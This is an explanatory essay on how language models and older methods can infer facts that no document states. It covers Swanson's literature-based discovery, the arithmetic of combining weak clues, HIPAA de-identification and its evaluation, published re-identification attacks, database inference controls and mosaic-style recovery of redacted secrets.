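# Language models that infer unstated relationships: risks for medical records and hazardous technical knowledge

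## How a model can state a relationship that no document states

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. In the process it learns facts, which it can combine with each other and with text a user provides, so some of its answers appear in no document. For example, a patient's hospital notes may never mention a diagnosis, but the drugs, test results and clinic visits they list can leave little doubt about what it is.

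An unstated relationship is a link between two people, facts or steps that other facts imply but no available document states. Inference means working out a fact from other facts rather than finding it written down. Medical privacy and the control of hazardous technical knowledge both depend on keeping certain facts out of documents, so a machine that can infer those facts could weaken both, though how much is disputed. This kind of reasoning is older than language models, and its best-known case comes from a library school.

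### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared the titles of two sets of medical articles by hand. One set dealt with Raynaud's disease, in which cold can cut off the blood flow to a patient's fingers. A few of those articles reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. The other set dealt with dietary fish oil and included reports that it thins the blood and makes red cells more flexible. Neither set cited the other. Swanson combined the findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He later wrote in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) that nobody had suggested this before.

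The argument is that A (fish oil) affects B (the state of the blood) and B affects C (Raynaud's disease), so perhaps A affects C. Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions like this, which have not been published even though two literatures together contain every premise.

The "perhaps" is needed because the chain is not a proof. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to help, or do something else that cancels the benefit. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) that joining the two literatures only flags a link that may be worth investigating. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested this link in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long cold took to trigger an attack in their fingers. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose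 from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease behind it, five of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks during the test, against one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit. Swanson's inference was therefore right for some patients and wrong for others, and the original chain gave no way to tell the two groups apart.

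Fish oil was also one of many candidates for a link to Raynaud's. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* described a network of 112,805 terms drawn from nearly 12.9 million records in the medical database MEDLINE, and ranked the terms that shared connections with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections. Terms like "blood", "females" and "males", which connect to nearly everything, came near the top of such lists. A second measure, meant to favour informative links, ranked fish oil even lower, at 1,512th.

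Generating A-to-C links is therefore easy, but picking the good ones is hard. In the 1990s, Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program that listed the words two sets of titles had in common, after discarding about 5,000 uninformative ones, and left a human expert to decide which of the remaining words pointed to a real argument. Later systems relied on fixed medical vocabularies, which, according to *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025), confined them to well-covered subjects and meant they handled ordinary prose poorly. A language model can read ordinary prose and has background knowledge, so it can take over some of the expert's sorting. To predict relationships that nobody has yet published, for example, *Hakken* (2026) combines a language model with a network that tracks how links between scientific concepts change over time. *The Past and Future of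 AI Scientists* (2026) points out that most paths through a large web of concepts are scientifically meaningless, and that experiments still have to determine which ones are meaningful.

### How weak clues add up

Swanson's case has a single chain with a strong link at each end, but facts about people more often emerge from several weak clues.

Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 100, so the odds that a given person has it are 1 to 99. Suppose also that three clues, such as a type of drug, an unusual test and a change of diet, are each five times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by five.

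| Clues present | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 1:99 | 1% |
| One | 5:99 | about 5% |
| Two | 25:99 | about 20% |
| Three | 125:99 | about 56% |

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 have a condition, and that each of three clues appears in half of the people who have it and a tenth of those who don't. If the clues occur independently within each group, all three appear in 125 people with the condition and 99 without it. The three clues together therefore make the condition more likely than not, although each one alone is weak evidence.

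This result depends on the clues being independent, which means that among people with the condition, having one clue makes the others no more likely, and that the same holds among people without it. Clues in real records often aren't independent. If one doctor always orders the drug, the test and the diet together, and nobody gets one without the others, the three clues count as one and the probability stays at about 5%. If the clues are only partly linked, so that once the first is known, each of the other two is only twice as common among people with the condition as among people without it, the odds are 20:99, or about 17%. Dependence can also raise the probability, when two clues almost never occur together in people without the condition but often do in people with it. The more familiar mistake is to treat linked clues as separate, which produces confident answers that the evidence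 does not support.

The probability also depends on how common the condition is. For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, the same three independent clues give a probability of only about 1%, and it would take six such clues to exceed 50%. This calculation measures how much confidence a set of clues can justify, whether a person or a model makes the inference. It does not describe what happens inside a language model, which does not write out odds.

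Clues can also identify a person. De-identification is removing names, dates, addresses and other identifiers from a record before sharing it, and re-identification is connecting such a record back to the person it describes. Re-identification relies on quasi-identifiers, which are details such as a birth date or a rare diagnosis. Each one narrows the group of people the record could describe, and a few together may narrow it to one. Lermen, Joshua Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can now re-identify pseudonymous users of an internet forum with high precision from the ordinary writing in their posts.

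### Repeating, reading and recalling

A model that states a sensitive fact may have produced it in any of three ways, which require different remedies.

A model may state a relationship by repeating text or facts it stored during training, which is called memorization. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data in this way. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) cites the incident as a privacy leak. Memorization involves no inference, because a document already stated the fact.

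The model may instead infer the fact from text in its prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, a leading model at the time, answered Melbourne because the hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre associated with that city. Staab and colleagues observe that memorization can expose only what was in the training data, whereas this kind of inference works on any text given to the model, including text written after its training ended.

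The model may also infer the fact by combining pieces it learned in training, without having them in the prompt or writing out intermediate steps. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately gives the right name has presumably joined two facts it learned separately, the singer's birth year and that year's winner. Evans is also cautious about this inference, because an outsider often cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen it somewhere. Experimenters therefore have to choose questions whose answers the model is very unlikely to have memorized.

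In practice, models combine these routes. To place the commuter, GPT-4 needed both the comment in its prompt and information about hook turns from its training. A model with web access can also retrieve the clues itself. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) treats this as a separate role, the model as "search engine", alongside "data-store" and "inference engine".

Removing a sentence from the training data stops a model from repeating it, provided no other copy survives. The model may still infer what the sentence said from facts scattered across the remaining data, unless someone recognises enough of those facts as clues and removes them too. Removal also doesn't affect clues that a user pastes into the prompt.

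In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published a catalogue of 21 risks that lists leaking private information separately from correctly inferring it. They wrote that the victim may not notice any difference, but that the root causes are entirely different. Leaks happen because a model stores training data, and technical changes to training can reduce them. A model can correctly infer information even about a person who appears nowhere in that data, by applying what it has learned about other people. To reduce this risk, they suggested preventing models from making certain kinds of inference. They labelled leaking an "observed" risk and inferring an "anticipated" one. They also expected harm from wrong guesses, since an employer or a government agency may act on a false inference as readily as on a true one.

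Research on AI and privacy has focused much more on memorization than on inference. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on the subject, published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the type of incident each addressed. Of these, 48.4% addressed leakage of training data, 5.8% addressed inferring people's attributes from available text or images, and 0.2% addressed compiling scattered public facts about a person. There is therefore much less evidence about inference, and the shortage of findings does not show that it is safe.

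### What the relationship connects

The simplest unstated relationship links a person to an attribute, such as a diagnosis, a pregnancy or a home city. Most privacy research is about this kind of relationship.

Some unstated relationships are between people. *Construction of Genealogical Knowledge Graphs From Obituaries* notes that most electronic health record systems do not record which patients are related, but these relationships can often be inferred. If two patients each name the same woman as their mother on an emergency-contact form, they are siblings or half-siblings, though neither form mentions the other patient. Researchers used contact details and this general sort of inference to identify 3,244,380 family relationships among patients at Columbia University's medical centre. *Medical records-based chronic kidney disease phenotype for clinical care* reports grouping them into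 223,307 families, the largest with 134 members. The researchers used a purpose-built algorithm, not a language model, and wanted the families for research on inherited disease. Someone who knows that one patient has a hereditary condition could use the same links to infer that the patient's relatives are more likely to have it, though those relatives may have disclosed nothing.

In technical work, the relationship is between steps of a procedure. Two documents may each describe part of a process without stating that the parts belong together, or in what order. Trade-secret law has long treated such a link as valuable in itself. A company can own a secret made up entirely of publicly known components if its way of combining them is unique and gives it an advantage. Knowing how the steps connect does not make someone able to carry them out. That may also take tacit knowledge, the practical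 skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions.

### Protection by leaving something out

People protect patient records and dangerous procedures in the same way, by removing the sensitive part and leaving the rest available because it is useful. A hospital that shares records for research takes out names and other identifiers, as privacy rules require. A developer worried about weapons may use training-data filtering, which means removing documents on a dangerous subject before training a model. Both protections hold only as long as nobody can work out the missing part from the rest. Swanson's method could be used to recover either kind of information. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) lists viruses as weapons among the subjects Swanson later took up.

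Officials who guard state secrets argued about this problem decades ago. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at the US nuclear site at Oak Ridge, explained what officials there called the keystone principle. If a whole picture is secret, at least one key piece of it must be secret too, or anyone could assemble the picture from public pieces. Quist concluded that classifying a mere collection of public facts is pointless, because an adversary can make the same collection, and that if the collection reveals a secret, officials failed to protect the right piece. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, instead allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal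 individually.

Choosing the keystone under Quist's rule is hard, because clues that each multiply the odds by five look harmless individually, and removing any single piece may not be enough. Quist also limited the rule to collections that a clerk could put together, and dealt separately with collections to which a compiler had added expert judgment. If a language model can select and connect facts as an expert would, it can easily turn the first kind of collection into the second.

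Some people today think that removing sensitive facts is enough protection, because the remaining facts are usually too sparse, or too hard to combine correctly, to reveal much. Others think the removed facts can still be inferred, because the facts kept for their usefulness are the ones that imply them. A third group would regulate the inference itself, with rules on who may draw a conclusion about a person or a process and what they may do with it, regardless of where the underlying facts came from.

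## The view that removing sensitive facts protects well enough

People who hold this view accept that someone will occasionally work out a removed fact, but they think removal makes this rare and difficult, and that locking the data away would do more harm. *Global healthcare fairness* (2022) makes this argument for large public collections of patient records. It argues that the risk of re-identification will never be zero, so society has to choose an acceptable level and allow sharing below it. Otherwise, it argues, medical progress would slow. This would harm developing countries most, as they would find it even harder to get their patients into such collections.

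*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for the notes and letters that clinicians write in ordinary prose. Mental health services record little in any other form, so a ban on sharing prose would leave their patients with less research than other patients get. A patient representative quoted in the paper called the current neglect of this text an "atrocious waste".

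### Two routes under US law

US hospitals de-identify records under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. They can use either a checklist, called Safe Harbor, or a specialist's judgment, called Expert Determination.

The federal regulation *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists 18 categories of identifier that a hospital must remove under Safe Harbor. They include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital may keep only the year from dates tied to the patient, and it must put all ages over 89 into one group. It may keep the state from the address, and the first three digits of the ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. The last category covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must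 also have no actual knowledge that the remaining facts could identify someone. Diagnoses, drugs and test results may stay, and following the list does not determine what a reader could infer from them.

Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical training certifies that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the privacy rule, sets no numerical limit in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). It describes the risk that remains after either de-identification method as "very small" but "not zero". Once the data meet the standard, the privacy rule no longer restricts what anyone does with them.

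Experts ask whether a detail stays the same over time, whether a source that gives names also contains it, and how few people share it. A blood glucose reading is a poor identifier because it changes and rarely appears in public next to a name. A birth date is a good identifier, and combined with sex and a five-digit ZIP code, it singles out more than half of US residents, according to an estimate in the guidance. With only the year of birth and three ZIP digits, as Safe Harbor allows, the figure drops to about 0.04%.

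The price of outside data also affects the risk. North Carolina gave away its list of registered voters, while Wisconsin charged over $15,000, so an expert might judge the same hospital data riskier in North Carolina. Because prices, computers and data sources change, some experts put an expiry date on their certificates.

*De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* (2012) estimates the risk of re-identification in insurance claims from 113,000 patients, prepared for a public data competition. Matching the claims against California's voter list would be expected to identify 0.0005% of the patients, or less than one person. Another simulated attack correctly re-identified 0.84%, or about 950 people. Whether 950 is acceptable is a judgment about the value of the data.

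### Finding identifiers in prose

A hospital can remove names from a table by deleting a column, but to remove them from prose, software must first find each one. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a free tool that combines several detectors to do this. Fixed patterns find text in a regular format, such as phone numbers. A smaller model trained on labelled hospital notes finds names and places. A general language model, running on a single graphics card inside the hospital, lists anything in the note that looks identifying. The tool then replaces everything that any detector flagged.

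Researchers score such tools by recall, the share of true identifiers found, and precision, the share of removed passages that were identifiers. On a development set of nursing notes, Burkin's patterns alone found 26% of identifiers, the trained model 87% and the language model 96%. Together, the trained model and the language model found 99%, but precision was 57%, down from 88% for the language model alone, so more than four in ten removed passages were harmless. When Burkin asked the language model to double-check its findings, it threw out about a quarter of the true identifiers. In the final test, on other nursing notes, the fullest version missed 10 of 889 identifiers. On hospital discharge summaries, it found 95%.

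The software can replace a name with a neutral placeholder or a surrogate, which is a realistic false name. With surrogates, a real name the software missed is hard to tell from the false ones around it.

Recall varies widely by category and by hospital. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 1,381 notes from Stanford. The best two averaged 90% recall across nine categories, but none of the four found more than 66% of locations. A smaller model the team trained on Stanford notes found 79% of hospital names there but only 39% in an older collection from elsewhere.

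Software can find nearly all identifiers and still leave at least one in many documents. Burkin's discharge summaries contain about 59 identifiers each. If software had 99% recall and its misses were independent, about 45% of summaries would still contain an identifier. In practice misses cluster, so fewer documents would be affected, and a stray date or a common first name seldom identifies anybody.

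### Thirteen detectors at once

The best recent results for this view come from Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), who compared 15 detectors, eight of them language models, in *The Text Beside the Image*. They recommend running 13 of them together and replacing anything that at least one flags. They dropped the other two because they were very slow and added nothing. In a blog post with the same title, Maier (2026) concluded that with enough detectors, pseudonymizing clinical text (replacing its identifiers with surrogates) "has become very safe".

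| Documents | Recall for people's names | Ordinary text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 400 German discharge letters | 99.98% | 13% |
| 1,268 court judgments | 99.6% | 15% |
| 5,994 news and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic | 93.5% | 7% |
| 58,636 e-mails | 99.1% | 38% |

In the discharge letters, the detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. The team then attacked the processed documents. One attack matched the most common surrogates to the most common real names but identified nobody. Another compared the words that surround a person in different e-mails. It ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original e-mails. After replacement, that fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. The chance rate was 0.03%.

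The detectors had missed most of what leaked. When the team replaced only passages that two detectors agreed on, the number of names left readable in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rate rose to 5%. Maier advises focusing on finding more identifiers and worrying less about how to replace them.

For a third attack, the researchers gave a language model one marked mention of a person and ten candidate names. On court judgments, the model chose correctly 34% of the time with placeholders and 11% with surrogates, against 10% by chance. Maier and colleagues think the model was trained on the public judgments and had memorized who was in them, and that a false name misled it. On the discharge letters, which are not freely available, it did no better than chance with either kind of replacement. Removing a name from a document therefore protects less if the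 original is in a model's training data.

The medical study is good evidence that software can now find nearly all ordinary names in German discharge letters, but it is weak evidence about anything else in them, so "very safe" overstates the result. The letters had already lost their real identifiers, so the team inserted invented ones and measured how many the software found. It left dates in place, although Safe Harbor would remove them. When every type of identifier is counted, 9.5% of letters and 13.3% of patients still had something exposed. The e-mail-style attack had only a 2.7% success rate on the letters even before replacement, and Maier and colleagues write that the near-zero results afterwards "describe the corpus more than the protection". Because the study had no real identities to check against, it could not measure whether somebody who knew a patient, or a model with web access,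 could recognise that patient from the medical history.

### Identifiers that nobody had labelled

A recall figure is only as reliable as the list of identifiers used to calculate it. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, found gaps in their own list. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes from the cancer service of a Texas children's hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 96% of them, while a purpose-built Stanford tool found 76% when run without its usual list of patients' details. The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as mistakes.

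An expert reviewed 49 of the 414 and judged every one a true identifier. They were mostly local terms, such as the hospital's initials, the names of its buildings and codes for its operating rooms. In a note about a child with a rare cancer, the name of a specialist building can greatly reduce the number of patients the note could describe. The team relabelled the ten notes with the most disagreement, and Sonnet 4.6's measured recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%, although its output had not changed. When the prompt named the missing kinds of identifier, recall rose to 98%.

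Choosing the ten worst notes exaggerates the drop, and all the notes came from one hospital. The same problem can occur elsewhere, though, because annotators and software can miss the same identifiers, and a score that compares the software's output with the annotators' labels will not reveal those misses. Maier and colleagues avoided incomplete human labels by inserting the identifiers themselves, so they did not count any local abbreviations already in the letters as identifiers.

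Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, surveyed tests of language models on de-identification and found them hard to compare because many used private data and they reported different measures. Published accuracy for GPT-4 ranged from 41% to 99% on versions of the same public benchmark, without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy is a poor measure because most words in a note identify nobody, and leaving them unchanged counts as correct. In tests by Altalla' and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 99% accuracy while missing 17% of the identifiers. Standard scores also treat deleting a drug name and deleting the word "the" as equal errors, and Aghakasiri and colleagues found only one earlier paper that had checked whether de-identification removed medical facts.

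Software will still miss some identifiers, so Ford and colleagues treat it as one of several safeguards. In Britain, approved researchers usually work on clinical text inside a secure system, where they need permission to bring in other data and staff check results before release. Ford and colleagues estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the chance that software misses an identifier (1–3% for the best tools), the chance that an attacker can tell it from the fake identifiers that replaced the others, and the chance that an attacker gets access at all. They put the last two near zero, so the estimated risk is tiny.

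This is a strong argument for secure systems, but it depends on controls that no longer apply once a hospital publishes its data. The calculation also covers only missed identifiers. Ford and colleagues say that unusual events, such as leaving prison on a particular date, could also identify a patient, and that nobody can quantify this risk in free text until someone has read or structured it.

### Attempts to re-identify real patients

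Laboratory scores matter less if hardly anyone re-identifies patients in practice. For *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched for published attacks on any kind of personal data and found 14, six of them on health records. The attackers re-identified 26% of records on average, and 34% in the health cases, but with so few studies the true health figure could be anywhere from 0 to 74%.

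Most of the data behind these high rates had barely been protected. In the best-known case, a researcher found the hospital record of the governor of Massachusetts by matching birth date, sex and ZIP code to a voter list that cost $20. Safe Harbor would have reduced the birth date to a year and the ZIP code to its first three digits at most. Only one of the six attacks on health data targeted data that met a recognised standard, and it re-identified 2 of 15,000 records (0.013%). Defenders of de-identification conclude that the well-known failures happened because it was done badly.

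El Emam and colleagues were more careful and called the evidence insufficient to judge whether the methods work. All four advise governments and companies on de-identification, and a *Correction* (2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in that business. El Emam later joined Branson, Good and colleagues in a deliberate attempt to re-identify patients in an anonymized drug-trial report. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (2020) describes the attempt, which targeted 500 US patients and produced six suspected matches.

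Published attempts are a biased sample. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in the 2011 review, mostly to demonstrate a risk, so they had good reason to publish their successes. Someone who re-identifies patients for gain would want to keep it secret. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who matched loan applications to a cancer registry to find out which borrowers were ill. A literature search would not find a case like that unless someone disclosed it. Such omissions hide some of the risk, but the sample also overstates it, because failed attacks make less interesting papers and people tend not to attack well-protected data.

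Later reviews have not filled the gap. Ford and colleagues still relied in 2025 on the search published in 2011, which ended in October 2010, long before modern language models. They note that none of the six attacks on health data it found involved clinical text. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) extended the search to November 2024 but concentrated on data in tables. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (2020) attributes the lack of knowledge about prose to hospitals having shared so little of it.

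The best real-world evidence for this view is probably MIMIC, a US collection of intensive-care records that includes clinicians' notes and is open to researchers who apply. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) reports no known re-identification since MIMIC's first release in 1996. MIMIC has had thousands of users, but they have mostly been researchers with no wish to identify anyone, and for most of that time an attacker would have had to read the notes personally.

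### Stolen records

Defenders also argue that inference is a minor danger compared with theft and misuse by insiders. A thief who takes a hospital's working files gets names and diagnoses together and has nothing to infer. El Emam and colleagues report that HHS recorded 252 large breaches, affecting over 7.8 million patients, between late September 2009 and the end of 2010. Ford and colleagues cite a US study that counted more than 90 million health records leaked or hacked from 2019 to 2021, mostly from internal servers or through e-mail. On this argument, de-identification is most useful because it reduces the number of copies with names on them. If hospitals came to think it pointless and shared identifiable records instead, more people would be exposed to the more common harms of theft and misuse.

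That is a good reason to keep removing names, but a weaker reason to disregard inference, because hospitals must report leaks while nobody counts the people identified by inference. The study of 90 million records also looked for patients who had been re-identified or harmed and found none. If a search finds no victims after leaks on that scale, it would be unlikely to detect a few people identified from research data, so the absence of known harm offers little reassurance in either case.

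The two dangers can also make each other worse. To put a name to a de-identified record, an attacker needs another source that contains names, and a stolen patient file is an excellent one. The banker in the anecdote, if it is true, was an insider who got the diagnoses by matching records.

### Raising the cost of hazardous knowledge

The argument for removing hazardous technical facts is also that recovering them takes effort. Quist objected to classifying collections of public facts because an adversary can make the same collection, but doing so takes time and expertise, much as getting Wisconsin's voter list takes money. Some people will give up, and others will connect the wrong steps. A developer who filters dangerous documents out of training data may therefore reduce the number of people who succeed, even if a determined expert can recover what is missing. The benefit is larger if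 the work also takes hands-on skill, and smaller if a filtered model can infer the missing facts.

A low average risk is less reassuring for hazardous technical knowledge than for medical records. When an attacker re-identifies 2 patients in 15,000, the other 14,998 keep their privacy. But once one person works out a dangerous procedure, they can pass it on to people who could never have worked it out themselves. Deterring 99% of individuals therefore would not provide 99% protection, though imperfect withholding still helps if it delays the first success or keeps the number of capable people small.

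Removing sensitive facts also protects them only while inferring them remains difficult or expensive. HIPAA experts who put an expiry date on a certificate can demand stronger protection for the next release of the data, but neither they nor the publisher of a technical paper can recall copies already in circulation.

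## The view that inference undoes the removal

People who hold this view think removing a sensitive fact often achieves little, because the remaining facts still depend on it. Their argument predates language models. Much of it comes from research on statistical databases in the 1970s and 1980s, and some of its best examples use only subtraction.

### Two harmless totals

Suppose a hospital ward reports, without naming anyone, that six of its patients have a certain condition and that five of those six are not 81. If only one patient on the ward is 81, she must be the sixth, and anyone who knows her age can work out her diagnosis.

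In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer called the task of preventing such deductions the inference problem. They had in mind computer systems that show doctors full records but hospital administrators only totals. Farkas and Jajodia surveyed research on the problem in *The Inference Problem* (2002).

Refusing any question that only one or two patients match would not prevent this. The ward's system would refuse to say how many patients aged 81 have the condition, but it would still give the two totals above, because six patients match one question and five match the other. The difference between the totals is the refused answer. Researchers use the term "tracker" for the extra patients that an attacker adds and then subtracts. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that trackers can almost always get around a minimum group size.

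Stronger defences make a system less useful. For example, it could stop trackers by refusing any question about a group that overlaps heavily with a group in an earlier question. But once it had given a total for all patients, it could answer almost nothing else, because every other group falls within that one. Denning and Schlorer saw no practical use for this defence.

The ward could instead round its totals to the nearest five. Six and five would both become five, which hides the diagnosis. But if the true totals were eight and seven, they would become ten and five. Since the rounded totals differ, the true ones must too, so a reader who knows that only one patient is 81 can infer that this patient has the condition.

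Denning and Schlorer wrote that until the late 1970s every defence had seemed easy to get around, too restrictive or too hard to build. But by 1983 they believed that refusing some questions and adding some random error could protect people well enough for many uses.

Subtraction is also only one way to infer a fact. Lipton and Wong (1984) pointed out that people can work out confidential values from expert or common knowledge. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, gives a medical example. A list of each doctor's patients may be harmless, and so may a list of the drugs each doctor prescribes, but connecting patients to drugs can reveal the patients' diseases. If a doctor has only one patient, the two lists show exactly which drugs that patient was prescribed, but if the doctor has 50, they give only a weak clue about each patient.

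### Sex, birth date and ZIP code

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, among insurance records covering about 135,000 state employees and their relatives. Six people on the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, had his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that sex, birth date and ZIP code were likely to single out 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. The number of possible combinations helps explain the 87%. Two sexes, about 36,500 birth dates in a century and about 33,000 ZIP codes make 2.4 billion combinations, and the population was then 248 million.

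People are spread unevenly over those combinations, so many still share one. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but could not explain the gap from Sweeney's 87%. Golle assumed that births fall evenly through the year. If *n* people in a ZIP code have the same sex and birth year, the chance that no one else in the group shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)^(n−1). That is about 87% in a group of 50, 62% in a group of 174 and 6% in a group of 1,000. Old people in a small town are therefore much easier to single out than students in a college town.

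Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, used the same formula to argue that the voter list did not prove the record was Weld's. The list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so a man with the same birthday could have been missing from it. About 150 to 175 men of Weld's age lived in his ZIP code, and Barth-Jones put the chance that no other had his birthday at 62% to 66%. These figures seem too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. If about 35% of the men were missing from the list, as Barth-Jones estimated for the city's adults, the chance is nearer 85%.

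Barth-Jones thinks news coverage made the match certain. Weld had collapsed in public, and reporters had published the hospital, the dates, the tests and the diagnosis. Barth-Jones concludes that the case was unusual, which is fair, since few patients make the news. But the coverage also meant somebody could have found the record without the voter list, using facts about the illness, some of which Safe Harbor still leaves in.

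Sweeney later tried the method on members of the Personal Genome Project, who publish their genetic data. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that 579 of them had given their sex, birth date and ZIP code, and that Sweeney's team named 241, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct. People whose details are unique in the population therefore cannot always be identified, although 42% is still a high rate.

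Safe Harbor blocks this attack well. By Barth-Jones's count, its rules would have hidden Weld among about 7,300 people. Sweeney's answer, quoted in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, is that any unique set of facts, demographic or not, can identify someone if it appears both in the de-identified data and in a source with names. Ohm, in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), cites research on Netflix customers. Knowing when and how a customer had rated any three films was enough to single out more than 80% of them, and people had not generally thought of film ratings as identifiers before then.

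An attacker may also learn a diagnosis without finding the right record. Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, makes details vaguer until every combination of quasi-identifiers in the data is shared by at least *k* people. An example table in *k-Anonymity* lists 11 patients with *k* set at two. Two of them are white men born in 1967 with the same partial ZIP code, and both have chest pain. Someone who knows that a neighbour is one of these two men cannot tell which row is his, but still learns that he has chest pain.

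Attackers can also infer deleted relationships between people, much as the Columbia researchers inferred family relationships from patients' contact details. In *Preserving the Privacy of Sensitive Relationships in Graph Data* (2007), Zheleva and Getoor studied graph data, which represents people as points and the relationships between them as lines. They compared five ways of removing data to prevent such inferences, which differed in how much data they removed and how much privacy they preserved. They assumed an attacker who could already predict relationships accurately, so their results don't show how common such attackers are.

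### Useful or perfectly anonymous

Ohm, a law professor, drew the broadest conclusion from this research: "Data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." One source of support is a proof by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork that, for any useful database, some piece of outside information would reveal something private when combined with it. In Dwork's example, someone publishes the average height of Lithuanian women. An attacker who knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than that average can then work out her height.

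Ohm admits that nearly all of the disclosure here comes from the attacker's prior knowledge, and that banning height statistics would be foolish. The proof therefore shows only that the risk is above zero, which HHS and other defenders of de-identification already accept. It applies equally to a dataset that exposes one patient in a billion and to one that exposes half its patients.

Ohm's evidence that the risk is large comes from Brickell and Shmatikov, who compared common ways of anonymizing data with deleting everything except the one field under study. In their tests, even modest gains in privacy destroyed almost all of the data's usefulness. This is evidence of a steep trade-off, but only for the methods and data they tried. They also measured how much better an attacker could guess a sensitive fact, not how many people an attacker could name.

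Ohm also argues that the risk grows, because each connection between two datasets helps someone connect a third, and nobody can undo a connection once others have copied it. For example, someone who links a film-rating account to a username can look for the same username on a support forum for abuse victims. This is a good reason to expect re-identification to get easier, but Ohm wrote that it was hard to predict whether most people would be seriously exposed in months, years or decades.

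### Secrets assembled from released documents

Intelligence services similarly worry that an adversary can assemble a secret from individually harmless items, an idea known as the mosaic theory. Governments also use this theory to justify withholding documents that look innocent. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a message sent to Colin Powell in 1987, which the US government released twice with different passages blacked out. One version mentioned talks about restructuring Egypt's debt. The other hid Egypt but left in a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A newspaper had reported in 1984 that Egypt let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, these details suggest that the message was about using debt relief to get permission for more such ships to pass.

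A reviewer can prevent this by looking up earlier releases of the same document. Checking a document against everything else that is public is much harder, and Rollings and Oard tested whether software could help. They took 4,000 questions whose answers a reader has to piece together from Wikipedia paragraphs, and treated the answers as secrets. For each question, they gave several programs ten paragraphs. One paragraph stood for a document awaiting release, and they deleted its sentences one at a time to see whether each program could still answer the question.

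GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, worked out up to 2,370 of the secrets. In 1,380 of those cases, no single deletion stopped it. A program built specially for such questions worked out 2,722, including 2,083 that no single deletion could block. A deletion that stopped one program often failed to stop another. Deletions chosen by testing GPT-4o blocked at most 45% of the specialised program's inferences that a single deletion could have blocked. A government reviewer would have the same difficulty, because the reviewer does not know which program an adversary will use.

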